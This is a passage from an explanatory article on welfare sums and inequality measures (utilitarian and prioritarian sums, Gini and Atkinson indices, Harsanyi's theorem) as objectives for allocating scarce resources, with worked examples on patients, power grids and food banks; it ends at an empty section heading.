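# Welfare sums and inequality measures as objectives for allocating scarce resources and risks

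## What does it mean to maximise a welfare sum or to minimise inequality?

Welfare sums and inequality measures are two ways to judge how a scarce resource, or a risk, is distributed across a group of people. A welfare sum scores each person's outcome separately and adds the scores. An inequality measure quantifies the gaps between people. Adding up well-being goes back to the philosophers Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, while economists developed inequality measures mainly to compare distributions of income. Researchers who plan health care, food banks and power grids have since adopted both as objectives, which means they choose the allocation that makes the welfare sum as large as possible or the inequality measure as small as possible.

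### The planner's problem

The planner is whoever makes the decision, such as a hospital board, a regulator, or an engineer whose software will make it. Each option leads to an outcome distribution, a list of what each person ends up with. If three patients can expect two, six and thirteen more years of healthy life, the distribution is (2, 6, 13). To choose between distributions, the planner needs a social welfare function, a rule that assigns each distribution a number, with higher numbers for better ones.

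*A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2021) describes a medical case in which the budget is too small to treat everyone who needs treatment. Each patient has a cost of treatment, an expected number of quality-adjusted life years (years of life, marked down for poor health) without treatment, and a number of extra years with it. The planner decides whom to treat. Costs and expected years are matters of fact or forecast, but the social welfare function is a choice, which the paper leaves to the planner.

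The same structure applies to electricity grids. On a sunny day, a local grid may be unable to carry all the power that its customers' solar panels could supply, so the operator has to make some customers cut back. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes three rules for doing so. The operator can minimise the total cut, minimise the largest single cut, or maximise the sum of the logarithms of the power that each customer still delivers. The structure also applies to risks. In a numerical example in *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026), three people start with probabilities of death of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and a series of reallocations brings them towards 0.5 each. The expected number of deaths is 1.5 throughout, so a planner who counts only expected deaths has no reason to prefer one allocation to another.

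### Three kinds of objective

One kind of objective is a sum of terms, each of which depends on only one person's well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* calls a social welfare function of this form additively separable. The simplest example is the utilitarian sum, which adds up everyone's well-being. Another is the sum of logarithms, which counts a rise from two years to four as much as a rise from five to ten, so an extra year counts for more when it goes to someone who has fewer. This is one of the prioritarian sums, which apply an increasing concave function to each person's well-being before adding. Ranking options by the sum of logarithms gives the same order as ranking them by the product of the outcomes, which is easier to calculate by hand.

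The second kind of objective, an inequality measure, depends only on how much people's outcomes differ. *Equity in Stochastic Healthcare Facility Location* (2021) distinguishes an index that measures only inequity from a function that reflects both equity and efficiency.

Functions of the latter sort form the third kind, which combines a total or an average with a penalty for inequality. The rule "make the worst-off person as well off as possible", which economists call maximin and associate with the philosopher John Rawls, is harder to classify. Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, group it with the inequality measures as a pure measure of fairness. Hall and colleagues treat it as a combination, since the worst-off person's outcome equals the average minus that person's shortfall from the average. Their grouping seems better for a planner's purposes,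 because the lowest outcome rises when everybody gains, whereas an inequality measure may not change.

### The Pareto and transfer principles

The Pareto principle helps in judging any of these objectives. Under this principle, one option is better than another if it is better for some people and worse for nobody. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2025) distinguishes this strong form from a weak one, which applies only when every person gains. An objective that fails the weak form therefore also fails the strong one.

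Under the transfer principle, also called the Pigou–Dalton principle, moving a fixed amount from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if it doesn't reverse their positions. A doctor can't move a year of life from one patient to another, but a planner can compare two options that differ in that way. For example, (4, 6, 9) and (5, 6, 8) both total 19, but the second is better under the transfer principle. The sum of logarithms and the maximin rule also rank the second higher. The utilitarian sum ranks the two equally, so it satisfies only the looser version in Chen and Hooker's guide, which requires that a transfer not make things worse.

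Chen and Hooker also report a doubt about the principle raised by the economists Alain Chateauneuf and Patrick Moyes. A transfer that narrows the gap between two people may widen the gap between one of them and a third. For example, moving a year from the third patient to the second changes (2, 6, 13) to (2, 7, 12), which widens the gap between the first and second patients from four years to five.

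### The Gini coefficient

The best-known inequality measure takes its name from the Italian statistician Corrado Gini. The Gini coefficient is the average absolute gap between pairs of people, divided by twice the mean. Cowell (2006), in *Inequality*, writes it for n people with outcomes x₁ to xₙ and mean μ as

G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all i and j) / (2n²μ)

The sum runs over all n² ordered pairs, including each person paired with themselves. For (4, 6, 9) there are nine pairs. Three are self-pairs with a gap of zero, and the gaps of 2, 3 and 5 each occur twice, so the gaps total 20 and average 2.22. The mean outcome is 6.33, so the coefficient is 2.22 / (2 × 6.33), or 0.175. Perfect equality gives a coefficient of zero. Doubling everyone's outcome doesn't change the coefficient, because the gaps and the mean both double.

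Some authors leave self-pairs out of the Gini coefficient, which raises every coefficient for a group of three by half. This doesn't change how the options rank if they all involve the same number of people, but figures from different papers may not be comparable. For two people with outcomes of 1 and 2, Hall and colleagues report a Gini coefficient of 1/6, while *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (2026) reports 1/3.

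### Four options for three patients

Suppose a planner can treat three patients in four ways, P, Q, R and S. For each option, the table gives each patient's expected years of healthy life and the option's score under five objectives.

| Option | Years of healthy life | Total | Product | Worst-off patient | Gini coefficient | Total × (1 − Gini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2, 6, 13 | 21 | 156 | 2 | 0.349 | 13.7 |
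| Q | 4, 6, 9 | 19 | 216 | 4 | 0.175 | 15.7 |
| R | 5, 5, 5 | 15 | 125 | 5 | 0 | 15.0 |
| S | 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 27 | 3 | 0 | 9.0 |
| Best | | P | Q | R | R and S tie | Q |

The two principles give the planner little guidance. The Pareto principle ranks Q and R above S, but it does not rank the other four pairs, because in each of them choosing either option over the other would leave somebody worse off. The transfer principle by itself ranks none of the pairs, since no two options have the same total.

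A utilitarian planner chooses P because it yields the largest total, 21 years. The fact that thirteen of those years go to one person does not affect the sum. A planner who maximises the sum of logarithms chooses Q. Moving from P to Q doubles the first patient's years and reduces the third patient's by about 31 per cent, and the doubling is the larger change on a logarithmic scale. A planner who follows the maximin rule chooses R, which gives the worst-off patient three more years than P does but gives the group six fewer in total.

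The Gini coefficient is zero for both R and S, so a planner who cares only about minimising it has no reason to prefer five years each to three years each. S has a lower coefficient than Q, so the planner must prefer S, although all three patients do better under Q. This preference violates even the weak Pareto principle, and philosophers call a move from Q to S levelling down. *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* contains a smaller example, in which minimising the index leads a grid operator to prefer utilities of (1, 1) to (2, 1), although this makes one customer worse off and the other no better off.

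How serious this problem is depends on which other options are available. *Equitable Mechanism Design for Facility Location* (2025) studies siting problems in which agents' utilities depend on how far they must travel. In these problems, at least one of the solutions with the lowest Gini index of utilities is always Pareto efficient, meaning that no other solution is better for somebody and worse for nobody. In the table, option R is such a solution. Without R, S would be the only option with the lowest coefficient.

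The obvious fix is to bring the total back in, most simply through a weighted average, (1 − λ) × total + λ × (1 − Gini), where λ is a number between zero and one. Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, object that nobody can say what a given λ means, because the total is in units of benefit and the Gini coefficient has no units. The four options illustrate this problem. With outcomes in years, P is best up to a λ of about 0.92, Q from there to about 0.96, and R above that. If the same outcomes are measured in months, the totals become twelve times larger but the Gini coefficients don't change. A planner who had chosen a λ of 0.94 would then switch from Q to P, even though no patient's prospects had changed.

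Multiplying the total by one minus the Gini coefficient, as in the last column of the table, avoids the problem and gives the same ranking in years and in months. Eisenhandler and Tzur (2019) use this objective in *The Humanitarian Pickup and Distribution Problem* for a food bank whose vehicles have limited capacity and limited time each day to collect donations and deliver them to welfare agencies. The product also respects the Pareto principle. With three patients, it equals 5/3 of the lowest outcome, plus the middle one, plus 1/3 of the highest, so a gain to any patient raises it. *Optimizing generalized Gini indices for fairness in rankings* (2022) traces the Gini index's conflict with Pareto to its division by the total, and multiplying by the total cancels that division. The product still fixes the rate of exchange between equality and the total, and Chen and Hooker ask why that rate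 should suit every application.

The choice of objective also changed who got the money in a small lending experiment in Chen and Hooker's 2022 paper. They took 200 people at a time from a German credit dataset, gave them random loan requests, and divided a fixed fund among them. Each person's benefit was the loan times the predicted probability of repayment. Maximising the total benefit gave older applicants a larger share of what they had asked for than applicants under 35. Maximising the sum of logarithms instead brought the shares closer together, but applicants as a whole received less. Because the requests were invented, the experiment illustrates the mechanism but is little evidence of how large the effect would be at a bank.

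### What counts as an outcome

Every column of the table rests on the assumption that patients' outcomes are comparable. Hall and colleagues work out which comparisons each rule requires. To use the utilitarian sum, the planner must be able to compare one person's gain with another's loss. The maximin rule requires only a judgement of who is worse off, and combining the average with a Gini penalty requires both kinds of comparison. The product requires neither, provided that each person's gains can be measured from a fixed worst case, such as zero years of life.

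Rules that disagree when outcomes are measured in healthy years can agree when they are measured in well-being. Suppose that the first patient gets three times as much well-being out of a healthy year as the others do, perhaps because the others will be poor and alone. In units of well-being, the options become P (6, 6, 13), Q (12, 6, 9), R (15, 5, 5) and S (9, 3, 3). The totals are now 25, 27, 25 and 15, so the utilitarian planner switches from P to Q. The product of the patients' well-being triples for every option, so Q still has the largest. Q also has the lowest Gini coefficient, at 0.148, compared with 0.187 for P and 0.267 for R and S. Maximin ranks P and Q equally because the worst-off patient has 6 under both, but leximin, which breaks ties by comparing the second-worst-off, favours Q.

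Maximising a welfare sum and minimising inequality usually lead to different allocations when people benefit differently from the same resources. In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) imagines a disabled person, A, who gets half as much utility from any given income as another person, B. If utility rises with the square root of income and there are 100 units to share, the utilitarian sum is highest when B gets 80 and A gets 20. A then has less income as well as less utility from any given income. Minimising the Gini coefficient of incomes gives each of them 50, while minimising the Gini coefficient of utilities gives A 80 and B 20. Sen notes that the case covers only people who are worse off overall and also gain less from an extra unit of income, which is not true of everyone with a disability.

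Health planners must also choose whether to count money spent, years of healthy life or well-being. Equal spending leaves people with greater needs in worse health, so equalising health requires spending more on them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, income inequality that compensates for unequal needs is not bad, but a planner who minimises the Gini coefficient of incomes will try to remove it.

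## What does adding up individual evaluations commit a planner to?

A planner who adds up individual evaluations accepts that each person contributes to the total separately, so enough gains to some people can make up for a loss to someone else. The utilitarian sum and the prioritarian sum share this structure. If person i has well-being wᵢ, the utilitarian sum is

w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

and a prioritarian sum is

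g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ)

where g is strictly increasing and strictly concave. In other words, more well-being always raises g, but each further unit raises it by less than the one before. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) points out, there is only one utilitarian ranking but a whole family of prioritarian ones, since the planner still has to choose g.

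The same entry describes a case that the philosopher Thomas Nagel invented and Derek Parfit later put into numbers. A parent can move to the city, where a sick child can get treatment, or to the suburbs, where a healthy child will do better. In the city the healthy child has a well-being of 20 and the sick child 10. In the suburbs they have 25 and 9. The utilitarian sum is higher in the suburbs, at 34 against 30. Parfit's alternative, the Priority View, is that benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are. This could justify moving to the city, depending on how much more they matter. A parent who maximises the sum of logarithms still chooses the suburbs, because the product of the two well-being levels is 225 there and 200 in the city. With a more sharply curved function, g(w) = −1/w, the sum is slightly higher in the city, at −0.150 against −0.151.

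### Two reasons for a concave function

A planner could use a concave function for either of two reasons. The first is that an extra £1,000 usually adds more to a poor person's well-being than to a rich person's, so a function that converts money into well-being will be concave. A utilitarian can accept this and still add up well-being without weighting it. The second reason, which only a prioritarian accepts, is that a unit of well-being counts for less the better off its recipient already is.

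Matthew Adler, a legal scholar who defends prioritarianism, argues for the second reason in terms of claims. Each person has a claim to whichever option is better for them. If a transfer would take as much well-being from Iris as it would give Juan, the size of the stakes can't settle whose claim is stronger. If starting levels matter, Juan's is stronger because he is worse off. A utilitarian will deny that starting levels matter, so the argument mostly shows where the two sides disagree.

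Records of a planner's allocations cannot show which reason the planner had. Suppose a council divides hours of home care among its residents and always chooses the division with the largest sum of logarithms of hours. The councillors may believe that well-being is the logarithm of hours, and simply add it up. They may believe that well-being is proportional to hours, and take logarithms because they give priority to the worse-off. They may even believe that well-being is the square root of hours and take its logarithm, which is half the logarithm of hours and so gives the same ranking. The records show at most the combined function g(u(x)), where u turns hours into well-being, and many pairs of g and u give the same combination.

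The difference between utilitarian and prioritarian councillors appears once the council has a measure of well-being. Suppose it can raise the well-being of either someone at level 2 or someone at level 10 by one unit. The utilitarians are indifferent, while the prioritarians help the person at level 2.

John Broome has questioned whether prioritarianism really differs from utilitarianism. Given a prioritarian sum of g(w), one can define a new measure of well-being, w* = g(w), and the prioritarian ranking becomes a plain sum of w*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that w and w* disagree about which of two gains is larger, and that a measure of well-being has to be plausible on independent grounds, not chosen to fit a moral ranking. This answers Broome only if the size of a gain can be determined before deciding how much it counts. A planner also needs to distinguish a gain's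 size from its moral weight to avoid double counting. A curve estimated from how much happiness people get from money already reflects the smaller gains in happiness that extra money brings to richer people, and applying the same curve again to well-being would need a separate argument.

### From principles to a sum

So far the sum has been an assumption, but economists have also derived it from conditions on how a planner ranks distributions. The central step comes from Gerard Debreu's *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory* (1959), which relied on a geometrical result about families of parallel lines. This step needs three conditions.

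- Continuity: if one distribution is better than another, it remains better after sufficiently small changes to people's outcomes.
- The strong Pareto principle.
- Independence from unaffected people: the ranking of two options does not depend on the outcomes of people who fare equally well under both. For example, a planner who prefers (4, 6, 9) to (2, 6, 13) must also prefer (4, 20, 9) to (2, 20, 13), because the second person fares equally well within each pair.

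The third condition is the controversial one. With at least three people, the conditions together imply that the planner ranks distributions as if by comparing sums of the form f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ), with one function for each person.

To see why, suppose a planner ranks distributions of years of life among three people, and let a rise in the third person's years from one to two be the unit of value. Starting from (2, 3, 1), the planner might judge that raising the first person to four years is exactly as good as giving the third person the extra year, so that (4, 3, 1) is as good as (2, 3, 2). Starting from (4, 3, 1), the planner might judge the same of raising the first person to eight years. The first person's steps from two to four and from four to eight are then worth one unit each, and by independence they are worth one unit whatever the second person has. The same procedure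 for the second person might give steps from three to six and from six to twelve.

A step up for the first person is now worth as much as a step up for the second, wherever each starts. The planner can therefore score people by the number of steps they have climbed and add the scores. Continuity lets the planner use smaller steps to fill in the scores in between. Here every step is a doubling, so the scores are logarithms.

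With only two people, independence adds nothing to the Pareto principle, which already ranks the options by one person's outcome when the choice does not affect the other. An objective can then satisfy independence without ranking outcomes as any sum of identical functions would. The food-bank objective, total × (1 − Gini), is an example. For two people it equals 3/2 of the lower outcome plus 1/2 of the higher one, so a small gain counts three times as much for the worse-off person. If some sum of identical functions gave the same ranking, a small gain at level 1 would count three times as much as one at level 2, which would count three times as much as one at level 3. A gain at level 1 would then count nine times as much as one at level 3, but under the food-bank objective it counts only three times as much. Gonzales, who studies additive utility, gives a related example in which only two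 components can adjust freely enough to offset changes in the others. Independence does not then guarantee the Thomsen condition, a consistency requirement that every sum must meet.

Two familiar principles narrow down the functions. If swapping two people's outcomes never changes the ranking, everyone must have the same function, f. The transfer principle then makes f concave. Moving an amount d from someone at b to someone at a lower level a is an improvement only if

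f(a + d) − f(a) > f(b) − f(b − d)

so the same amount must always count for more at the lower level. When the outcomes are levels of well-being, the result is a prioritarian sum. The utilitarian sum satisfies every condition except the transfer principle.

The last condition is scale invariance, under which multiplying everyone's outcome by the same positive number does not change the ranking. Suppose that a small gain counts k times as much for someone with two years as for someone with four. By scale invariance it must also count k times as much at four years as at eight, and so on up the scale. If we write k as 2^ε, the weight on a small gain at level x is proportional to x^(−ε). Integrating this weight gives the power family:

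W = sum of xᵢ^(1−ε) / (1 − ε), if ε is not 1

W = sum of log xᵢ, if ε = 1

The number ε is the inequality aversion parameter. When ε is zero, the formula gives the plain sum, and as ε grows without limit, the ranking approaches leximin.

*An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2021) and *MCDA or preference-based social welfare functions?* (Sevilla, 2018), a health policy paper, both use this derivation, writing p for 1 − ε. Cousins requires only that a transfer not make things worse, which allows the plain sum, while Sevilla requires an improvement, which rules the plain sum out. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh, 2026) traces the family to the economist Anthony Atkinson's 1970 work. Engineers who allocate network capacity call it alpha-fairness and write α for ε. They call the case α = 1 proportional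 fairness, which Hall and colleagues list among the fairness rules that engineers have deployed at scale across the internet.

Scale invariance makes sense only if zero has a definite meaning. For ε of 1 or more, one person with an outcome of zero makes the sum minus infinity, however well everybody else does. Pardeshi and colleagues face this problem when they study a planner who repeatedly hands out a few identical items to a larger group. Anyone who gets nothing in a round has a utility of zero, so the product of utilities is zero whoever gets the items. They apply the welfare function to people's expected utilities instead, which fixes the mathematical problem but is also a substantive choice about risk.

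### What the parameter means

The easiest way to understand ε is through a small transfer that loses something on the way. Suppose the giver has twice as much as the receiver. Each unit taken from the giver then lowers total welfare by 1/2^ε times as much as each unit received raises it. At ε = 1 the transfer is worthwhile as long as at least half of the amount arrives, and at ε = 2 a quarter is enough. If the giver has r times as much, the share that must arrive is 1/r^ε. The table gives the largest share that a small transfer may lose without lowering total welfare.

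| Giver's outcome, compared with the receiver's | ε = 0 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 0% | 29% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 times as much | 0% | 50% | 75% | 94% |
| 10 times as much | 0% | 68% | 90% | 99% |

The acceptable percentage loss falls as the transfer grows, because the gap between giver and receiver narrows. If the giver has ten years, the receiver has five and the giver loses two, then at ε = 1 the receiver must gain at least 1.25 years, so at most 37.5 per cent of the transfer can be lost. *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy* (Adler, 2024) uses such leaky transfers to compare rules. Under leximin, a transfer that leaves the giver above the receiver's starting point is an improvement however little arrives, whereas under any prioritarian sum enough must arrive to outweigh the giver's loss.

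Which of the four options for three patients, P (2, 6, 13), Q (4, 6, 9), R (5, 5, 5) and S (3, 3, 3), is best also depends on ε. P is best until ε reaches a value between 0.5 and 0.6, and Q is then best until just below 5, where R replaces it. S is never best, since everyone does better under Q. The range for Q is wide because moving from Q to R gives the first patient only one more year, while the other two lose one and four. A planner who chooses R for the sake of the first patient must think it right for the others to lose five years in total so that the first can have five years instead of four.

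Planners often have to allocate something they cannot divide. Suppose there is one treatment and two patients. On a health scale from 0 to 100, patient A is at 40 and would gain 5, while patient B is at 60 and would gain 7. The plain sum is higher if B is treated, since 7 is more than 5. The sum of logarithms depends on proportional gains, which are 12.5 per cent for A and 11.7 per cent for B, so it is higher if A is treated. The choice switches from B to A as ε rises past about 0.84. Because the sum satisfies independence, the planner can choose between A and B without knowing anything about the other patients in the hospital.

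The two reasons for concavity lead to different defences of treating A. A utilitarian could say that gaining five points of health from 40 improves a person's life more than gaining seven from 60. A prioritarian could concede that B would gain more well-being but say that A's smaller gain counts for more. Doctors could check the utilitarian's claim by studying how patients live at different levels of health, but such studies would not settle whether A's smaller gain counts for more.

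### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, reached a sum by another route, which replaces independence from unaffected people with conditions on lotteries. A lottery here is any set of possible outcomes with their probabilities. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem for a fixed group of people, with these assumptions:

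- For each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person follows expected utility theory. It is possible to give every outcome a number, called a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, so that the better lottery always has the higher probability-weighted average.
- The overall ranking of lotteries, by how good they are for everyone taken together, also follows expected utility theory.
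- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for somebody, it is better overall.

It follows that overall utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. Mongin (1994) writes the result as u = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ + b, where the weights aᵢ and the number b are constants.

The proof assumes that two lotteries that are equally good for each person are equally good overall, so a lottery's overall value can depend only on the list of individual expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is the average of their expected utilities under the two. The overall value is also the average of the two overall values, because the overall ranking follows expected utility theory too. The same holds for any other odds, with weighted averages. A function that preserves averages in this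 way must be a weighted sum of the individual expected utilities plus a constant.

The theorem does not determine whose gains should count for more. A person's utility has no natural unit, so doubling all of Ann's utilities and halving her weight leaves the ranking unchanged. Equal weights are meaningful only once the planner has found a common unit for everyone's utility.

Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark pointed out another gap between Harsanyi's theorem and utilitarianism. The theorem's utilities come from rankings of lotteries and may not measure well-being. Suppose that, for each person, a well-being of 4 for certain is exactly as good as an even chance of 1 or 16, and that other gambles follow the same pattern. The logarithm of well-being then fits as a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, because log 4 is halfway between log 1 and log 16. If the planner weights everyone equally,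 Harsanyi's premises now lead to a sum of logarithms of well-being, which is a prioritarian sum with ε = 1. Reaching the utilitarian sum requires another premise, that a lottery is exactly as good for a person as the average well-being it offers. The gamble in the example averages 8.5, so under this premise it would be much better than a certain 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the premise Bernoulli and notes that most writers on the subject adopt it, although others dispute it.

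Greaves defends Harsanyi by denying that there was a separate, precise quantity for him to overlook. Greaves argues that before decision theory, words like "well-being" and "happiness" did not settle how large one gain was compared with another, so Harsanyi was entitled to use lotteries to make them precise. This defence seems fair, but it turns much of the disagreement into one about words. It also weakens the prioritarian reply to Broome, which depends on a scale of well-being fixed before anyone asks how gains should count.

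The premises can also be disputed. Someone who thinks equality is valuable in itself has reason to reject the third premise, because a lottery can give each person better prospects and still be certain to leave them unequal.

### Sacrificing the few

A common complaint against sums is that they permit a heavy loss to one person for the sake of small gains to many. Suppose a policy would lower one person's well-being from 40 to 10 and raise that of others from 60 to 61. Under the plain sum, the policy is an improvement once 31 people gain. Under a prioritarian sum, 84 people must gain at ε = 1, 275 at ε = 2 and about 20,000 at ε = 5. Arneson, in *Prioritarianism*, considers utilitarianism defective because it has no special concern for the very badly off, and these figures show how far a prioritarian sum corrects that defect. But for any fixed ε, enough small gains still outweigh the loss.

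A planner can rule out such trade-offs by adopting leximin, which satisfies the transfer principle and independence but not continuity. However, leximin can require extreme choices. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Darsh and a group of other people all have a serious chronic illness, and Darsh is slightly worse off than the rest because he also gets tension headaches. A pill can either stop his headaches from getting slightly worse or cure everyone else of the illness. Leximin requires giving it to Darsh, even if the group contains thousands of people. A planner could drop continuity and avoid such extreme choices by using one prioritarian sum and consulting a second only to break ties, but this would again allow the trade-offs that critics object to.

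Another reply is that a sum ranks outcomes but does not by itself determine which actions are permissible. A hospital could use one to rank its options and still refuse to harm one patient to benefit others. This reply addresses the most shocking cases, such as killing a patient for their organs. It helps less with ordinary scarcity, where every option leaves somebody untreated and none involves attacking anyone. In those cases, the protection for the badly off has to come from the choice of ε.

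### Comparing one person's gain with another's

Sums also require comparisons between people, and some economists doubt that such comparisons are meaningful. Adler illustrates the problem with four people whose levels of well-being are (9, 25, 49, 1) in outcome x, (4, 25, 16, 36) in y and (21, 21, 21, 21) in z. With the square root as g, z is best, with 18.3 against 17 for y and 16 for x. He then changes the units and zero points person by person, for example by multiplying the fourth person's numbers by 400. Every comparison within a single life stays the same, but now y is best, with 139.3 against 112.3 for z. If there is no fact about how one person's scale relates to another's, there is no reason to think either ranking is more correct than the other.

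This objection gives a planner no reason to replace sums with leximin or a rule that weights people by rank, because the change of units also alters the rankings that both rules produce in Adler's table. The objection applies to the Gini coefficient of well-being too.

Some sums require more comparisons between people than others. According to Hall and colleagues, if a planner can compare the sizes of people's gains but not their levels of welfare, weighted plain sums are the only rules that satisfy continuity, the weak Pareto principle, and the condition that the ranking of two options depends only on how people fare under those two. A prioritarian sum also requires comparing levels. In the one-treatment example, adding 100 to both patients' health scores leaves their gains unchanged, so the plain sum still favours B. But A's proportional gain is now 3.6 per cent and B's is 4.4 per cent,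 so the sum of logarithms favours B too. A planner who uses logarithms therefore has to justify where the scale's zero is set.

Adler replies to the sceptics that comparisons between people are a matter of common sense, although choosing the best way to make them raises contested ethical questions, as does any other method of judging policies. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng proposes a unit for them, the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice, an idea that goes back to the economist Francis Edgeworth. People make such comparisons all the time, as Nagel's parent must, and it would be odd to say that nobody can ever tell whether one person's broken leg is worse than another's stubbed toe.

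Common sense helps less when the options are close. With logarithms, A's lead over B in the one-treatment example is less than one percentage point. If B would gain 7.6 points instead of 7, B should get the treatment, and few hospitals can estimate a patient's prospects that precisely.

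## How is an inequality index derived from a welfare sum?

An economist can turn a welfare sum into an inequality index by measuring how much welfare a group loses because its outcomes are unequal. Dalton (1920), in *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes*, explained the idea by comparing income with rainfall. Farmers object to very uneven rain because it reduces the harvest. Dalton argued that very unequal incomes are similarly objectionable because they reduce the total welfare people get from income.

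### Dalton's index and its flaw

Dalton assumed that welfare adds up across people, that everyone gets the same welfare from the same income, and that each extra unit of income adds less welfare than the one before. An equal division of a given total income then produces the most welfare. Dalton defined inequality as the welfare that an equal division would produce, divided by the welfare that the actual distribution produces. The ratio is one when incomes are equal and higher otherwise.

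Suppose that a person's welfare is the logarithm of their outcome plus a constant, c. The average of the logarithms is the logarithm of the geometric mean, which for n people is the nth root of the product of their outcomes. Dalton's index is therefore

(log of the mean + c) / (log of the geometric mean + c)

The constant doesn't affect the choice of a planner who maximises the sum, because it adds the same amount to every option. But it changes the index and can change which of two distributions counts as more unequal. For example, one pair of patients might have two and eight years to live, and another pair ten and fifty. If the planner sets welfare at zero for someone with one year to live, the index is 1.161 for the first pair and 1.095 for the second. If the planner sets zero welfare at one day instead, the figures are 1.031 and 1.033, so the second pair counts as more unequal.

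Dalton knew that the constant needed a value and suggested basing it on the lowest income that gives a person positive welfare, though he admitted that this would be hard to estimate. Schwartz and Winship, in *The Welfare Approach to Measuring Inequality*, describe this as a measurement problem, because Dalton's index needs a scale of welfare with a true zero, while the sum needs only the relative sizes of people's gains. Even if a planner had a view about where the zero lies, such as the point at which life is barely worth living, it would be odd for a ranking by inequality to depend on that view when the ranking by total welfare does not.

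### Atkinson's repair

In 1970 the British economist Anthony Atkinson solved this problem by comparing outcomes instead of welfare. According to Aaberge, Bourguignon and colleagues (2017), in *Tony Atkinson and His Legacy*, Serge-Christophe Kolm had published similar ideas a year earlier, but Atkinson learned of them only after a journal had accepted his own paper.

Atkinson's method starts from the equally distributed equivalent, or EDE. This is the level which, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good as the actual distribution. If the planner's welfare sum adds up f(xᵢ) for each person, the EDE is the number e that solves

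n × f(e) = f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ)

Adding a constant to f adds n times that constant to both sides, so the solution stays the same. Multiplying f by a positive number doesn't change the solution either. A close parallel in the theory of risk is the certainty equivalent of a gamble, the guaranteed amount that a person would find as good as the gamble.

For the power family of sums, with inequality aversion parameter ε, the equation gives

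EDE = (average of xᵢ^(1−ε))^(1/(1−ε)), if ε is not 1

EDE = (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1/n), if ε = 1

The EDE is the ordinary mean when ε is zero and the geometric mean when ε is one. As ε grows without limit, it approaches the outcome of the worst-off person. The Atkinson index is the proportion by which the EDE falls short of the mean:

A = 1 − EDE / mean

Under option P, the three patients can expect 2, 6 and 13 years of healthy life. At ε = 1, the EDE is the cube root of 156, or 5.38 years. The mean is 7, so the index is 1 − 5.38/7, or 0.231. Under option Q, with 4, 6 and 9 years, the EDE is the cube root of 216, or exactly 6, and the index is 1 − 6/6.33, or 0.053. If the patients could share the remaining years equally, they could give up 23.1 per cent of the total of 21 years under P, or nearly five years, without any loss of welfare, but only one of the total of 19 years under Q.

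Dalton had considered comparing the arithmetic mean with the geometric mean, as Atkinson's index does at ε = 1, but in a footnote he called the result a "distinct, and inferior, measure". He objected that it stays the same when everyone's income rises by the same percentage, because he thought such a rise should reduce inequality. Atkinson required an index to stay the same in this case, which is why he used the power family.

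The EDE is also easier to interpret than the sum. At ε = 2, the power family's sum is −0.744 for P and −0.528 for Q, in units of 1/years. The corresponding EDEs are 4.03 and 5.68 years. Cousins similarly argues that in machine learning, a fixed margin of error means little if the objective's scale and units change with the parameter.

### The identity linking the index to the sum

Rearranging the definition of the index gives

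EDE = mean × (1 − A)

For a fixed number of people, the EDE also ranks options in the same order as the sum, because the sum equals n × f(EDE) and f is increasing. Maximising the welfare sum is therefore the same as maximising the mean discounted by the index. A planner who minimises A alone uses the same value of ε but ignores the mean.

The table shows how this affects the choice between the four options. Each cell gives the EDE in years, with the Atkinson index in brackets.

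| ε | P (2, 6, 13) | Q (4, 6, 9) | R (5, 5, 5) | S (3, 3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.00 (0) | 6.33 (0) | 5.00 (0) | 3.00 (0) |
| 0.5 | 6.20 (0.114) | 6.17 (0.026) | 5.00 (0) | 3.00 (0) |
| 1 | 5.38 (0.231) | 6.00 (0.053) | 5.00 (0) | 3.00 (0) |
| 2 | 4.03 (0.424) | 5.68 (0.102) | 5.00 (0) | 3.00 (0) |
| 6 | 2.49 (0.644) | 4.85 (0.235) | 5.00 (0) | 3.00 (0) |

The option with the highest EDE changes from P to Q and then to R as ε rises, and so does the option with the highest welfare sum. For any positive ε, a planner who minimises the index is indifferent between R and S, just like a planner who minimises the Gini coefficient.

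The index can also rise when nobody loses. If the best-off patient under Q got ten years instead of nine, the index at ε = 1 would rise from 0.053 to 0.068. The EDE would also rise, from 6.00 to 6.21, because the higher mean outweighs the added inequality.

The identity shows how much the mean must rise to offset a loss of equality, measured as 1 − A. *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality* (Creedy, 2021) gives an example in which the index rises from 0.25 to 0.30 and average income must grow by about 7 per cent to compensate. Moving from Q to P raises the mean by 10.5 per cent but, at ε = 1, lowers 1 − A by 18.8 per cent, so the planner should stay with Q.

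### Lorenz curves and Atkinson's theorem

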